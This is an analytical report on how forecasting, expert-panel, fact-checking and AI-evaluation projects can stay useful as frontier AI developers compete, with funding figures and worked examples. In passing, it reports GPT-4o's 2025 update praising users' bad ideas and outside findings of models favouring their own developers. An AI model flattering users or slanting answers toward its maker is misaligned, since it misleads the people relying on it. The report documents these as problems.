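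If the two people recover 90 of the 100 outcomes but none of the forecasts, a rival could collect most of the outcomes too, so the project should spend its money on recording forecasts. Four kinds of data have a better chance of passing the test.

Rare domains are the weakest of the four. Questions on existing platforms are skewed towards American politics, and also towards cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. A team that collects questions about, say, disputes over shared rivers would have few competitors. But if the outcomes are public, a rival can hire the same specialists and search the same archives. Rare domains also have few events, which limits what can be learned from the data. At 60 questions a year, it would take more than five years to collect the 340 needed to tell a 70% forecast from a 60% one.

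Private outcomes are harder for frontier developers to obtain. A foundation knows which of its grant recipients met their targets, and a hospital group knows which new wards opened on time. A developer would need the owner's permission to use these facts, but the owner can grant it, so the team should find out who holds the rights and for how long. Paywalls and crawler bans give weaker protection because a large company can buy a licence. Chandak and colleagues, for example, could not use Reuters or the Associated Press because both had barred crawlers.

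Forecasts recorded before the event are even harder to copy. A rival can have a model forecast past events, at the risk of leakage, but can't find out afterward what a group of engineers would have predicted in March 2026, because the engineers would already know what happened. This is why Finnveden thought experiments on how AI advice affects human forecasters might have to start soon. Once new models have been trained on data that includes the outcomes, the questions can no longer test those models, but the forecasts can still be used to judge which people and methods were reliable. To be useful later, each entry needs the exact question, the time of the forecast, the probability, the sources the forecaster read and the version of any model they used.

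Money can't shorten the wait for data that take years to mature. If a team asks 500 questions in January 2027 about events up to January 2030, a rival that starts in 2029 can copy the questions but not the forecasts made two years earlier. The team also has to keep operating during the wait, and a funder may want results within eighteen months. The team could choose questions so that a third resolve within three months, a third within a year and the rest later. The early results would show whether the questions are good, and whether officials or researchers use the forecasts, before the team commits to collecting forecasts for several more years.

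## Building track records and expert networks

A team that publishes dated forecasts before events happen and scores them afterward gradually builds a track record. People use a track record to decide whether to trust the next forecast, so it helps only if whatever was responsible for the old scores will also produce the new forecasts.

### What a track record belongs to

A good score may reflect one version of a model, a method that would work with other models, or an organisation that chooses models and methods well. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes separate rankings for models and for developers' own bots. The models are run on a fixed prompt, so their scores reflect the model. The bots' scores also reflect the scaffold and the developer's choices.

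Suppose a forecasting firm puts a new model inside its tool in September. These are the invented leads of the two versions over the plain-model baseline, in Brier points, if the gap on each question has a standard deviation of 0.10:

| Version | Questions | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, January to August | 600 | 0.020 | 0.012 to 0.028 |
| New model, September to November | 80 | 0.010 | −0.012 to 0.032 |

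The firm could truthfully advertise a lead of 0.019 across 680 questions. But customers can no longer buy the version that produced most of that lead, and the new one may do worse than the baseline.

The firm can repair the link by running both versions on the same questions before it switches. Because they share a scaffold, they will often give similar forecasts, so the gap between their scores should vary less and the test needs fewer questions. The firm has to do this while the developer still offers the old model. It should also publish:

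- a version number with every forecast, covering the model, prompts and search tools;
- each version's score, baseline and number of questions, next to the combined figures;
- the number of questions the tool skipped;
- any backtests, in a separate table.

The case for a method is stronger if its lead reappears with each new model. The part of an organisation's track record that carries over to a new model is its conduct, such as whether it publishes its misses and replaces old models promptly.

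Some forecasting systems change models automatically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a dashboard of AI models' estimates of the chances of disasters. A fixed rule selects the four eligible models with the highest scores on a capabilities index, at most one per model family, and the headline forecast is the median of their forecasts. Any track record will therefore measure the rule rather than any one model. The institute also publishes each model's own forecast, so readers can check whether a jump in the median came from news or from a new model.

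### How many questions it takes

Suppose a firm wants to show that its tool's Brier score is 0.01 better than a rival's, and the gap on each question has a standard deviation of 0.10. The observed lead reaches the edge of significance at the 5% level when it equals 1.96 standard errors:

questions needed = (1.96 × 0.10 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 384

With 384 questions, a firm whose true lead is 0.01 will pass the test only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the observed lead as to raise it. For an 80% chance of passing (80% power), the firm has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which gives 784 questions. For the two versions of the same tool, a standard deviation of 0.04 would reduce the number of questions to about 125.

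Few contests are that large. In their analysis of Metaculus's early 2025 tournament, Wilson and Bash compared bots with Pro forecasters on only 100 of the 424 questions. In spring 2026 the Pros led by 1.25 points on 99 questions, with a margin of error of about 3.6. With scores that variable, a 1.25-point lead would need more than 800 questions to be statistically significant. At about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take almost three years, and by then most of the bots would be running on different models.

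The Pros' lead has since shrunk further. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. It would take more than 500 times as many questions for a lead that small to become statistically significant.

These figures assume independent questions. In practice, if a ceasefire collapses, a forecaster who expected it to last may lose on ten questions at once. If a firm asks ten questions about each event, and the gaps on questions about the same event have a correlation of 0.3, it needs:

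784 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2,900 questions

That means 290 separate events. Asking more questions about each event soon stops helping, because at this correlation 50 events can never provide more information than about 167 independent questions (50 ÷ 0.3). A firm should therefore count events before it advertises the number of questions.

For rare catastrophes, there may never be enough cases to show which forecaster is better. AIRO puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030 at 0.47%, while the experts the institute surveyed gave 0.3%. If 0.47% were correct, it would take about 25,000 independent cases to show at the 5% level that AIRO had forecast better. Waiting longer helps little. Claude Opus 5 gave a 1.5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. If none has happened by then, that will favour Opus 5's forecast by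 odds of only about 1.06 to 1.

Trusting the people who are most accurate on questions that resolve soon may not get around this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tested this approach using a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so choosing the most accurate people would not have settled whose estimates to believe. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

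### Whether early reputation lasts

In his January 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden argued that whoever fills a niche first may gain a "semi-permanent advantage", because trust builds slowly. He compared this to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it explains its research thoroughly. He added that it is easier to win agreement on a method before anyone knows which side of a dispute it will support, because people who dislike its answers have a reason to call it unreliable.

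Forethought warned in a 2026 article that undeserved trust can also lock in, for example if a group with an agenda presents its tool as neutral. Finnveden's hope depends on the same mechanism, since a reputation that survives stronger competitors protects careless pioneers as well as careful ones.

Among human forecasters, superforecasters are the best test of the claim. Most earned the title by ranking in the top 2% of a tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) still recruited them from a list kept by the company Good Judgment, and it cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years. In that sense, their reputation has lasted for more than a decade and had a sound basis.

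It also spread to a subject where it was less deserved. These are the probabilities that participants in the 2022 tournament gave to AI results that came true:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

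Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Shortly before these results came out, METR (2025) and the institute had surveyed ten superforecasters and eight experts about what would follow if AI sped up its own development. It was sensible to include both groups, but the superforecasters had earned that title mostly in geopolitics, so it was a weak reason to trust them on this subject.

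AI forecasting firms have changed places much faster. Mantic's bot was fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, according to Telling the Future. When the contest ended on 5 September, FutureSearch was fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Preseen, third in the spring, missed the top five.

The firms also cite their betting returns. FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. His return shows skill, but it also depends on how much he bet and how often he reinvested his winnings. Journalists are much more likely to report the sixth-best result than the thousands of ordinary ones. FutureSearch's smaller return is easier to interpret, because the firm started with a large sum and bet where its AI disagreed with the market.

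Hürriyet Daily News reports that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers because they move fast when they expect to make money. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its industry might develop, and it has worked for the British government. These accounts come mostly from the founders and don't show whether a track record won the contracts.

A hedge fund can compare two forecasters within months and drop the worse one, so an early reputation probably protects a supplier only briefly there. A ministry that buys scenarios about regulation sees few outcomes, which makes suppliers harder to compare, so it may keep the first firm it trusts for years even if a later firm forecasts better. Good Judgment says its clients often ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. A good score on share prices or economic statistics is weak evidence of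 skill on those questions.

Reputation is therefore worth most to a project where lock-in could do the most harm. Forethought does not conclude that careful people should stay away, since some tool will get the advantage of being first. A forecasting firm could guard against lock-in by publishing a comparison of its forecasts with the newest plain model's every quarter, even when its own are worse, so that users know when to leave.

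### Asking experts when nobody can score the answer

No outcome can settle some questions, such as whether an AI system has outperformed professionals in every office job. For these, a project can build an expert network, a standing group of specialists who supply judgements, labels or reviews on request. In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden also suggested training models on feedback from superforecasters and policy analysts.

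The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a large, well-documented example. It began in June 2025, surveys its members about once a month, and is planned to run for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people policymakers would naturally consult, so they listed computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. Of the 4,013 people listed, 280 took part. Referrals and similar routes brought the number of experts to 339. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

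Each survey has five or six questions with written rules for settling the answer. For uncertain quantities, experts give a middle estimate, a low one that the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning. The median expert spends at least 44 minutes on each survey. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, and can win prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

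People who agree to take part differ from those who don't. Employees of leading AI developers made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. People with links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, a method from opinion polling. They adjust respondents' weights until the sample matches the target group on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeat until it matches on all of them. This doubled the weighted share of developers' employees to 16% and cut that of people with links to effective altruism to 12%.

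Weighting hardly changed the main results, which is reassuring about the characteristics it adjusted for. But weighting doesn't test whether a developer's employees who find time for a monthly survey think like their colleagues who don't.

LEAP can also settle a question by its own members' judgement. For example, it asks panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This gives a vague concept a definite test, but panellists are now predicting how a future panel will vote rather than what AI will be able to do.

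### How the panel's AI forecasts turned out

LEAP's early forecasts of AI progress were too low. In late 2025 it asked for forecasts of the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss was smaller than it looks. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had together already solved three.

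The next example is METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that a model completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was already close to the level forecast for the end of the year, and the forecast may still prove too low.

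Both misses come from the rapid improvement of general models, so they are weaker evidence than two independent errors would be. Experts also do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI reviewed another survey of forecasts for 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists also overestimated some technologies. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was about 0.01 million.

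A panel that keeps scoring its forecasts can be useful even when they are wrong. A minister who knows that LEAP's experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on coding benchmarks can treat their next median forecast as a cautious estimate. Prominent experts who give interviews rarely leave a record that allows this adjustment. LEAP also plans to identify its most accurate members and see how their views on other topics differ, although results from the 2022 tournament suggest that this may help little with long-term risks.

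### How durable an expert network is

The cost of such a network is not enough to stop frontier developers from building their own. They already buy expert judgement through data vendors, companies that recruit specialists such as doctors, lawyers and mathematicians to write and grade examples for training models. Paying all 339 LEAP experts for a full year would cost $678,000, which any frontier developer could afford but is a much larger sum for a charity. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $1,071,000 over two years for the panel, less than two years of those fees if every expert answered every survey.

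A project whose network only labels examples is easy to replace, because a developer could ask a vendor for 500 hydrologists' opinions on river disputes and train a model that might answer well enough without the hydrologists. A developer would find it harder to buy the experts' past answers or a reputation for having no stake in the result. Even an independent panel needs to take care over that reputation, since 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for five leading AI companies.

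Past answers matter because they show who has changed their mind. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A vendor that recruited new people in 2026 could measure opinion that year but not the change since 2025.

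Panellists' own use of AI also threatens the network. LEAP pays for accuracy, so a panellist who thinks a chatbot forecasts better has a reason to copy its answer. The survey's timer pauses when someone leaves the page, so it can't show whether they consulted a chatbot. If many panellists use the same few models, their errors will become more alike. By the formula for judging panels of AI models, 339 experts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent experts, and at 0.3 to about three. A network can respond by asking panellists for one answer before they use AI and another afterwards, and by interviewing a random sample by phone.

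AIRO raises a more basic doubt about human panels, because the institute that runs LEAP now gets risk forecasts from AI models, which don't tire and can update their forecasts as news arrives. For 2050, the models' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 6%, while LEAP's experts had given 2% on a similar question. Nobody can score either figure soon, so the case for keeping the human panel rests on its other benefits. It gives policymakers the opinions of identifiable kinds of specialist, with reasons, and a check on the models that doesn't come from another model. These benefits will disappear if officials stop caring what human experts think.

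Networks also take time to reach a stable membership. LEAP lost 23% of its experts between the first and second surveys, then 4% between the second and third. If a small network loses 23% of its members after the first round and 4% after each later one, it has to recruit 50 people to have about 30 left for the eighth quarterly round. Most of that loss comes between the first two rounds, so a team can find out whether its experts will stay by running just two rounds before it promises anyone a panel.

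## Taking on functions that earn little money

The fourth heuristic is to choose low-revenue functions in the hope of avoiding rich competitors. These are services of public value whose users will not or cannot pay enough to interest a large company. Many epistemic tools perform such functions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel depends on a foundation's grant because the policymakers who might use its results don't pay for them.

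But companies also do things that earn nothing directly. They have treated low-revenue functions in four ways:

- They ignore the function. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars and handle tens of billions in bets a month, according to the forum post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. But the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive points out in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that such markets have no good way to collect forecasts of what a policy would cause. His institute pays experts to make them.
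- They supply it as a by-product of a general model. Nobody had to build a separate product for chatbot users to start asking whether a claim is true.
- They supply it free for reputation or market share. Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness for anyone to use, and the $1 price of ChatGPT for federal agencies looks like a bid for market share.
- They start it and withdraw. Meta paid American fact-checkers for eight years and stopped in 2025.

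Choosing functions that earn little money works as intended only when companies ignore those functions. A company may still perform one as a by-product of other work, and once the by-product is accurate enough, it can permanently end the period in which a project provides something people would not otherwise have. A company may also offer the function for free to improve its reputation. This can take a project's users, but the offer may disappear when the company's priorities change.

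### What Coefficient Giving expected companies to leave undone

Coefficient Giving's request for proposals contains the most explicit forecast of which functions companies would neglect. The request was open by December 2025 and closed in early February 2026. It offered $8–10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years.

Coefficient Giving reasoned that AI companies improve their models mainly on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly worth money. It therefore expected them to fix glaring errors and unreliable research assistants but leave subtler biases alone. Companies even have a commercial reason to keep mild flattery, because users often like it and may be slightly less satisfied without it.

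The first half of the forecast is right about the direction of change. OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) that, with web search on, the new model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it shows that the company was working to reduce errors. Errors remain, as Forum AI's 2026 test of answers about elections showed. A project that finds glaring errors in general models is therefore still useful, but it competes with the companies' own engineers.

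The second half has done less well, because developers have worked on both political bias and flattery.

### Developers' own tests of bias and flattery

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached the same topic from opposing political sides. For example, a pair might ask for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Another model then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. These are the shares of pairs that passed:

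| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude graded the answers, which is a weakness, though Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader. Two rivals scored higher than Anthropic's own models, so the test doesn't look like simple advertising. The Washington Post's later comparison also found Gemini more balanced than ChatGPT.

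OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. The Post found that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer. The two results can both be right because they have different denominators. If one ChatGPT reply in 1,000 concerns a disputed political question and 10% of those replies are slanted, then 0.01% of all replies are slanted (0.001 × 0.1). A user who asks about gun control cares about the 10%. An outside evaluator can report that figure even when the developer prefers the other one.

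OpenAI's trouble with flattery fits Coefficient Giving's reasoning better than its forecast. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to praise users' bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that users in its trials had seemed to like the new version and that it had no launch test for flattery. Market incentives therefore favored flattery, as Coefficient Giving expected, until public ridicule countered them. OpenAI then built tests, and by its own figures the rate of flattering replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5.

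Developers therefore fix subtle faults that embarrass them. Coefficient Giving asked evaluators to publish their results on an accessible website and keep adding new models, hoping to encourage this kind of response through what it called a "race to the top". If an evaluator succeeds, developers will adopt the test, and the evaluator will then need another fault to measure.

Developers have the least reason to look for biases that favour themselves. Outsiders measured xAI's lenient treatment of bad news about xAI and Claude's more hopeful forecasts for Anthropic. Few customers complain about such biases because few can detect them. A project applying the fourth heuristic to bias would do better to start with these biases than with general political balance, where two frontier developers already offer free tests that it would have to improve on.

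### Meta's and Google's withdrawals from fact-checking

Fact-checking is a low-revenue function that Meta paid for and then stopped funding in the United States. On 7 January 2025 the company announced that it would end its partnership with American fact-checkers. *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) reported the decision from inside one of the affected organisations. The programme closed that April. According to Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*, Meta replaced it with Community Notes, short comments that users write and rate, initially using the same algorithm as X.

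Google withdrew its support for fact-checking in stages. In mid-2025 it stopped using ClaimReview in search. Fact-checkers add this code to their articles so that search engines can show who made a claim and whether it was true. According to beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, Google had told the European Union that people there saw the resulting labels 120 million times in the first half of 2024. A Google spokesperson said the change would not affect the pages' ranking or traffic. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) reported that by the end of July Google had also decided to stop funding AAP FactCheck in Australia. In October the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025) announced that it had lost all its support from Google, worth over £1 million in the previous year.

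The companies' motives are in dispute. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the fact-checkers politically biased. Full Fact thinks American technology companies felt they had to please the Trump administration. Either explanation would mean that the companies had paid partly for their reputation. The programme would then have lost its value to them when the politics changed, which a project can't prevent by doing better work.

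The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) found that Meta's programme supplied an average of 45.5% of fact-checkers' revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Over the year 38.3% of the organisations cut staff, and only 22.6% described their finances as sustainable. Other funding losses also contributed, including the end of USAID, the American aid agency, which had supported media in many poor countries.

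In the same year, 62% of these organisations gained readers, and 96.4% put none of their fact checks behind a paywall. A service can gain readers while it runs out of money, because its readers don't pay for it.

Most fact-checkers have survived so far. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in June, down about 6% from a peak of 464 in 2024. But more than 30 stopped in 2025 and only 10 began. Some survivors do less. The Dispatch, a conservative American site, vowed to continue after Meta left, but it had added only one piece to its fact-check section between October and the census, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab. Its editor hoped to restart.

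Meta may end its fact-checking programme in more countries. On 9 September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing its fact-checking partners there, though it set no date. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. Only 3% of the content debunked by the news agency AFP also received a note on Instagram, according to Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026). AFP is one of the partners that Meta might drop, so it has an interest in the comparison. A year after the American announcement, XYZ's *Zuckerberg zmienia zdanie w kwestii cenzury?* reported that Meta had no concrete plans to end the programme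 in Europe.

### How Full Fact replaced part of the money

A team that watches only its total yearly income can notice a funder's exit too late, because money from other funders can hide the loss. Google's grants to Full Fact fell from about £850,000 in 2024 to £360,000 in 2025, according to the charity's *Funding*, but its income rose from £2.9 million to about £3.05 million. Other funders, including the European Fact Checking Standards Network and the Peter Samuel Charitable Trust, more than made up the difference. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the charity still cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, at the end of 2025.

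Individual donations could not fill the gap. They grew by about 6%, from £403,139 to £426,692, after Full Fact ran an appeal for much of the year. They would have to more than triple to replace £1 million on their own.

Full Fact benefited from owning the AI tools that Google had paid for, because it could keep developing them. In 2026 it also won a £400,000 grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for the first year of a benchmark to test general models, which might replace the charity. The benchmark will score the models on accuracy, transparency about sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

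### Asking a chatbot instead

While the companies were cutting their support, users began asking chatbots to check claims for free. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to the Grok and Perplexity bots on X between February and September 2025. Full Fact published about 643 fact checks in all of 2025, according to its *Annual Review 2025*.

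On a sample of 100 posts that professional fact-checkers had already checked, Grok's bot agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The professionals agreed with one another 64% of the time, so no bot could have agreed with all of them on every post. Grok accessed through its API, rather than through the bot on X, agreed with the professionals at a rate not significantly different from the rate at which they agreed with one another. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

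Anyone who plans to offer quick verdicts on popular claims will have to compete with plain models. These are already nearly as good as the professionals, are free to the user and answer in seconds.

A chatbot with web search can find fact-checkers' verdicts on claims they have already checked, so tests on posts about those claims are weaker evidence of how well it handles new rumours. If fact-checkers close, chatbots lose a source of answers that few AI companies pay for. Only 2.9% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had an agreement with an AI company in 2025, and 62.8% did not block AI companies' crawlers. The Oversight Board's objection to Community Notes, that a free replacement can depend on the service it replaces, also applies to chatbots.

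A by-product can also misrepresent the original. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* describes a search result for its check on the size of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in London. Google displayed a passage from deep in the article that made the march appear to be about the Iraq war, with more than a million people attending. Full Fact had consulted experts on crowd sizes, but the result misled people who saw only the summary.

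### The end of the Forecasting Fund

A project that takes on a low-revenue function avoids a competitor but also lacks paying customers, so it needs another source of funding. For forecasting, that source was often Coefficient Giving. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after its request for proposals closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals, but expected to support fewer projects than planned.

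The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. In March, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) listed a wider call for programmes and events that still included forecasting and AI for epistemics. Money is therefore still available, but forecasting projects now have to compete with work on AI safety and policy.

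The closure came amid an argument over whether philanthropists should pay for forecasting at all. *Forecasting is way overrated*, written by someone who once ranked first on the forecasting site Manifold, estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without any tangible result, whereas donors can count the lives saved by malaria nets or the hens freed from cages. In his view, forecasters have a tool and are looking for a problem. He accepts that speculative bets can be worth making, but thinks donors must stop funding those that fail. He also argues that if forecasts were very useful, donors would spend most of the money on answers to important questions instead of on platforms.

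The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, who declared his interest, replied that much of the benefit of its work is confidential. He says the institute has informed frontier developers' decisions about their safety policies and advised senior American national security officials. He gives a public example of a tournament whose participants predicted that most AI benchmarks would soon saturate. That prediction helped prompt Coefficient Giving to fund better ones. He compares the institute with Our World in Data and think tanks, which also provide small benefits to many users. He concedes that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that he is uncertain whether the research will have enough impact.

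Donors can ask to see the confidential cases, but other people have to take them on trust. The public example is weak evidence of wider demand, since Coefficient Giving funded forecasting and so was not an ordinary customer. But it is unfair to hold research to the standard of malaria nets, because a trial cannot easily show what a minister would have decided without the research.

One commenter, who works on a platform for social science forecasts, suggested a way to narrow the dispute. She was confident that organisations and governments that together spend over $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, though she thought most would do nothing substantive with them. The benefit depends on how much of that spending forecasts inform and how much they improve it. If forecasts inform 1% of $100 billion and make that money go 1% further, the benefit is worth $10 million a year. If both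 figures are 0.1%, it is worth $100,000. Nobody in the discussion had measured either figure.

The institute's chief executive expects AI to cut the cost of a good forecast on any topic by a factor of more than 100. That would help a ministry that has many questions, but it would also weaken the case for paying an institute to answer them. Consistent with this expectation, the institute plans to put more of its effort into benchmarks and tools for AI forecasts.

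### The Transformative AI Fund

New donors may replace some of the money. In 2026 EA Funds, which pools donations for effective altruist causes, launched the Transformative AI Fund as its Long-Term Future Fund closed. The new fund focuses on AI safety and governance and names forecasting as a supporting field. It has about $1 million in seed money and is trying to raise more. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and it expects few above $300,000.

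The seed money would pay for six grants of $150,000 each across the fund's whole range. Grants of that size suit a pilot better than a service that has to run for years. The fund leaves established organisations to larger donors, so it is unlikely to fund a fact-checker that has lost a platform's support.

EA Funds expects much more philanthropic money to arrive as shareholders in AI companies grow rich, and cites an estimate of $37–100 billion a year. If that happens, projects that check AI companies may struggle to find a donor whose wealth doesn't depend on those companies.

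### Naming a payer for three years

Before a team takes on a low-revenue function, it can write down who will fund the work over the next three years and when each funder could stop. A law can create a source of funding, as audit rules may do for evaluators, but most teams will have to combine grants, contracts and donations.

Imagine a service that checks claims heard on Swahili-language radio. It costs $300,000 a year, or $900,000 over three years:

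| Payer | Amount over three years | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation, signed for two years | $400,000 | End of year 2 |
| Social media platform, renewed yearly | $450,000 | End of year 1 |
| Listeners' donations | $90,000 | Any month |

The total of $940,000 appears to be enough, but if the platform leaves after the first year, the total falls to $640,000, which would last about 25 and a half months at $25,000 a month. The team should either find a replacement funder before launch or plan a service that costs about $210,000 a year. In the fact-checkers' survey, 56.9% of organisations got at least half of their revenue from a single source, so most would also run short of money if they lost their largest funder.

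The team should also ask whether a company's free product would draw its users away. It can test this by asking 50 regular users to take their questions to the newest free chatbot for a month, then counting how many come back.

Whether people keep using a fact-checking service will depend on what they use it for. Someone who wants to know whether a rumour is true may never return. A listener who wants a radio station to correct itself needs a person to contact the station and keep asking, because a chatbot's private answer to one user puts no pressure on a broadcaster or a minister. Full Fact obtained 74 corrections and clarifications from politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others in 2025.

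If most of the 50 users stay with the chatbot, the team should drop the quick verdicts and see whether its payers would fund the corrections alone. If a company also offers corrections, the team should find out why. A company that offers them for its reputation may stop, so the team should keep its software, archive and contact list reusable.

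## Comparing candidate projects by the four heuristics

A team choosing between projects usually finds that each one does well on some of the four heuristics and badly on others. It can compare them by putting every project through the same estimates. The three candidates here are invented, and all the figures for them are illustrative:

- a drafting and research assistant for staff in the US Senate, which checks draft bills against existing law and finds earlier bills on the same subject;
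- a public test of how truthful popular chatbots are, which takes no money from developers and publishes new results every three months;
- an open bank of resolved forecasting questions in biosecurity, such as whether a country will report human cases of bird flu by a certain date, with forecasts that specialists made before the outcome.

### The Senate assistant

Senators' offices pay nothing for the Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT assistants that the Senate has cleared for its staff, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). The approval memo, reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, lists drafting, summarising and research among Copilot's uses. The plain-model baseline is therefore a product that is free to those offices and does roughly the same job.

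Senate staff don't have agents that can carry out multi-step tasks, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees cybersecurity there, also forbids AI platforms to access internal drives, shared folders or email on their own. An assistant with that access would be well ahead of the chat products, but the same rule would block it. A small team's assistant would have a window only if the sergeant at arms approved it before OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

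The estimates below assume a more modest version of the assistant that works only from public laws and bills. Its window closes when the Senate approves a general agent. One staffer told NPR that the Senate was vetting advanced tools for specific uses, without a timeline, and Senator Bernie Moreno hoped the Senate would allow outside systems in 2027. If approval is equally likely to come three or nine months after the assistant's launch, the expected window is six months.

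### The chatbot test

Without this project, someone who wanted to know how often a chatbot is wrong could ask a general model to grade the chatbot's answers. The project would grade them with models from several companies and have specialists check a sample. It needs independent funding, the freedom to publish, and judges that don't all come from one developer, but it can work with ordinary user accounts.

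Other groups could open a similar test, and a newspaper or university might already be planning one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an equivalent appears after six months and a 70% chance that it takes eighteen. The expected window is then 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 18 = 14.4 months.

A cheaper version would only collect existing benchmarks and explain their results. Coefficient Giving was open to funding such projects, which could suit a team with good writers and few engineers.

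### The biosecurity bank

A general model with search could write similar questions and look up most of the answers within weeks, so only the specialists' dated forecasts are hard to copy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another organisation starts recording such forecasts a year after the team does, and a 50% chance that nobody else does in the three years the team has planned for. The expected time during which only the team is recording them is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 36 = 24 months.

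The bank needs little independence from developers, because the outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of a model. A developer could even fund the bank, as long as the developer didn't get any questions or forecasts before everyone else.

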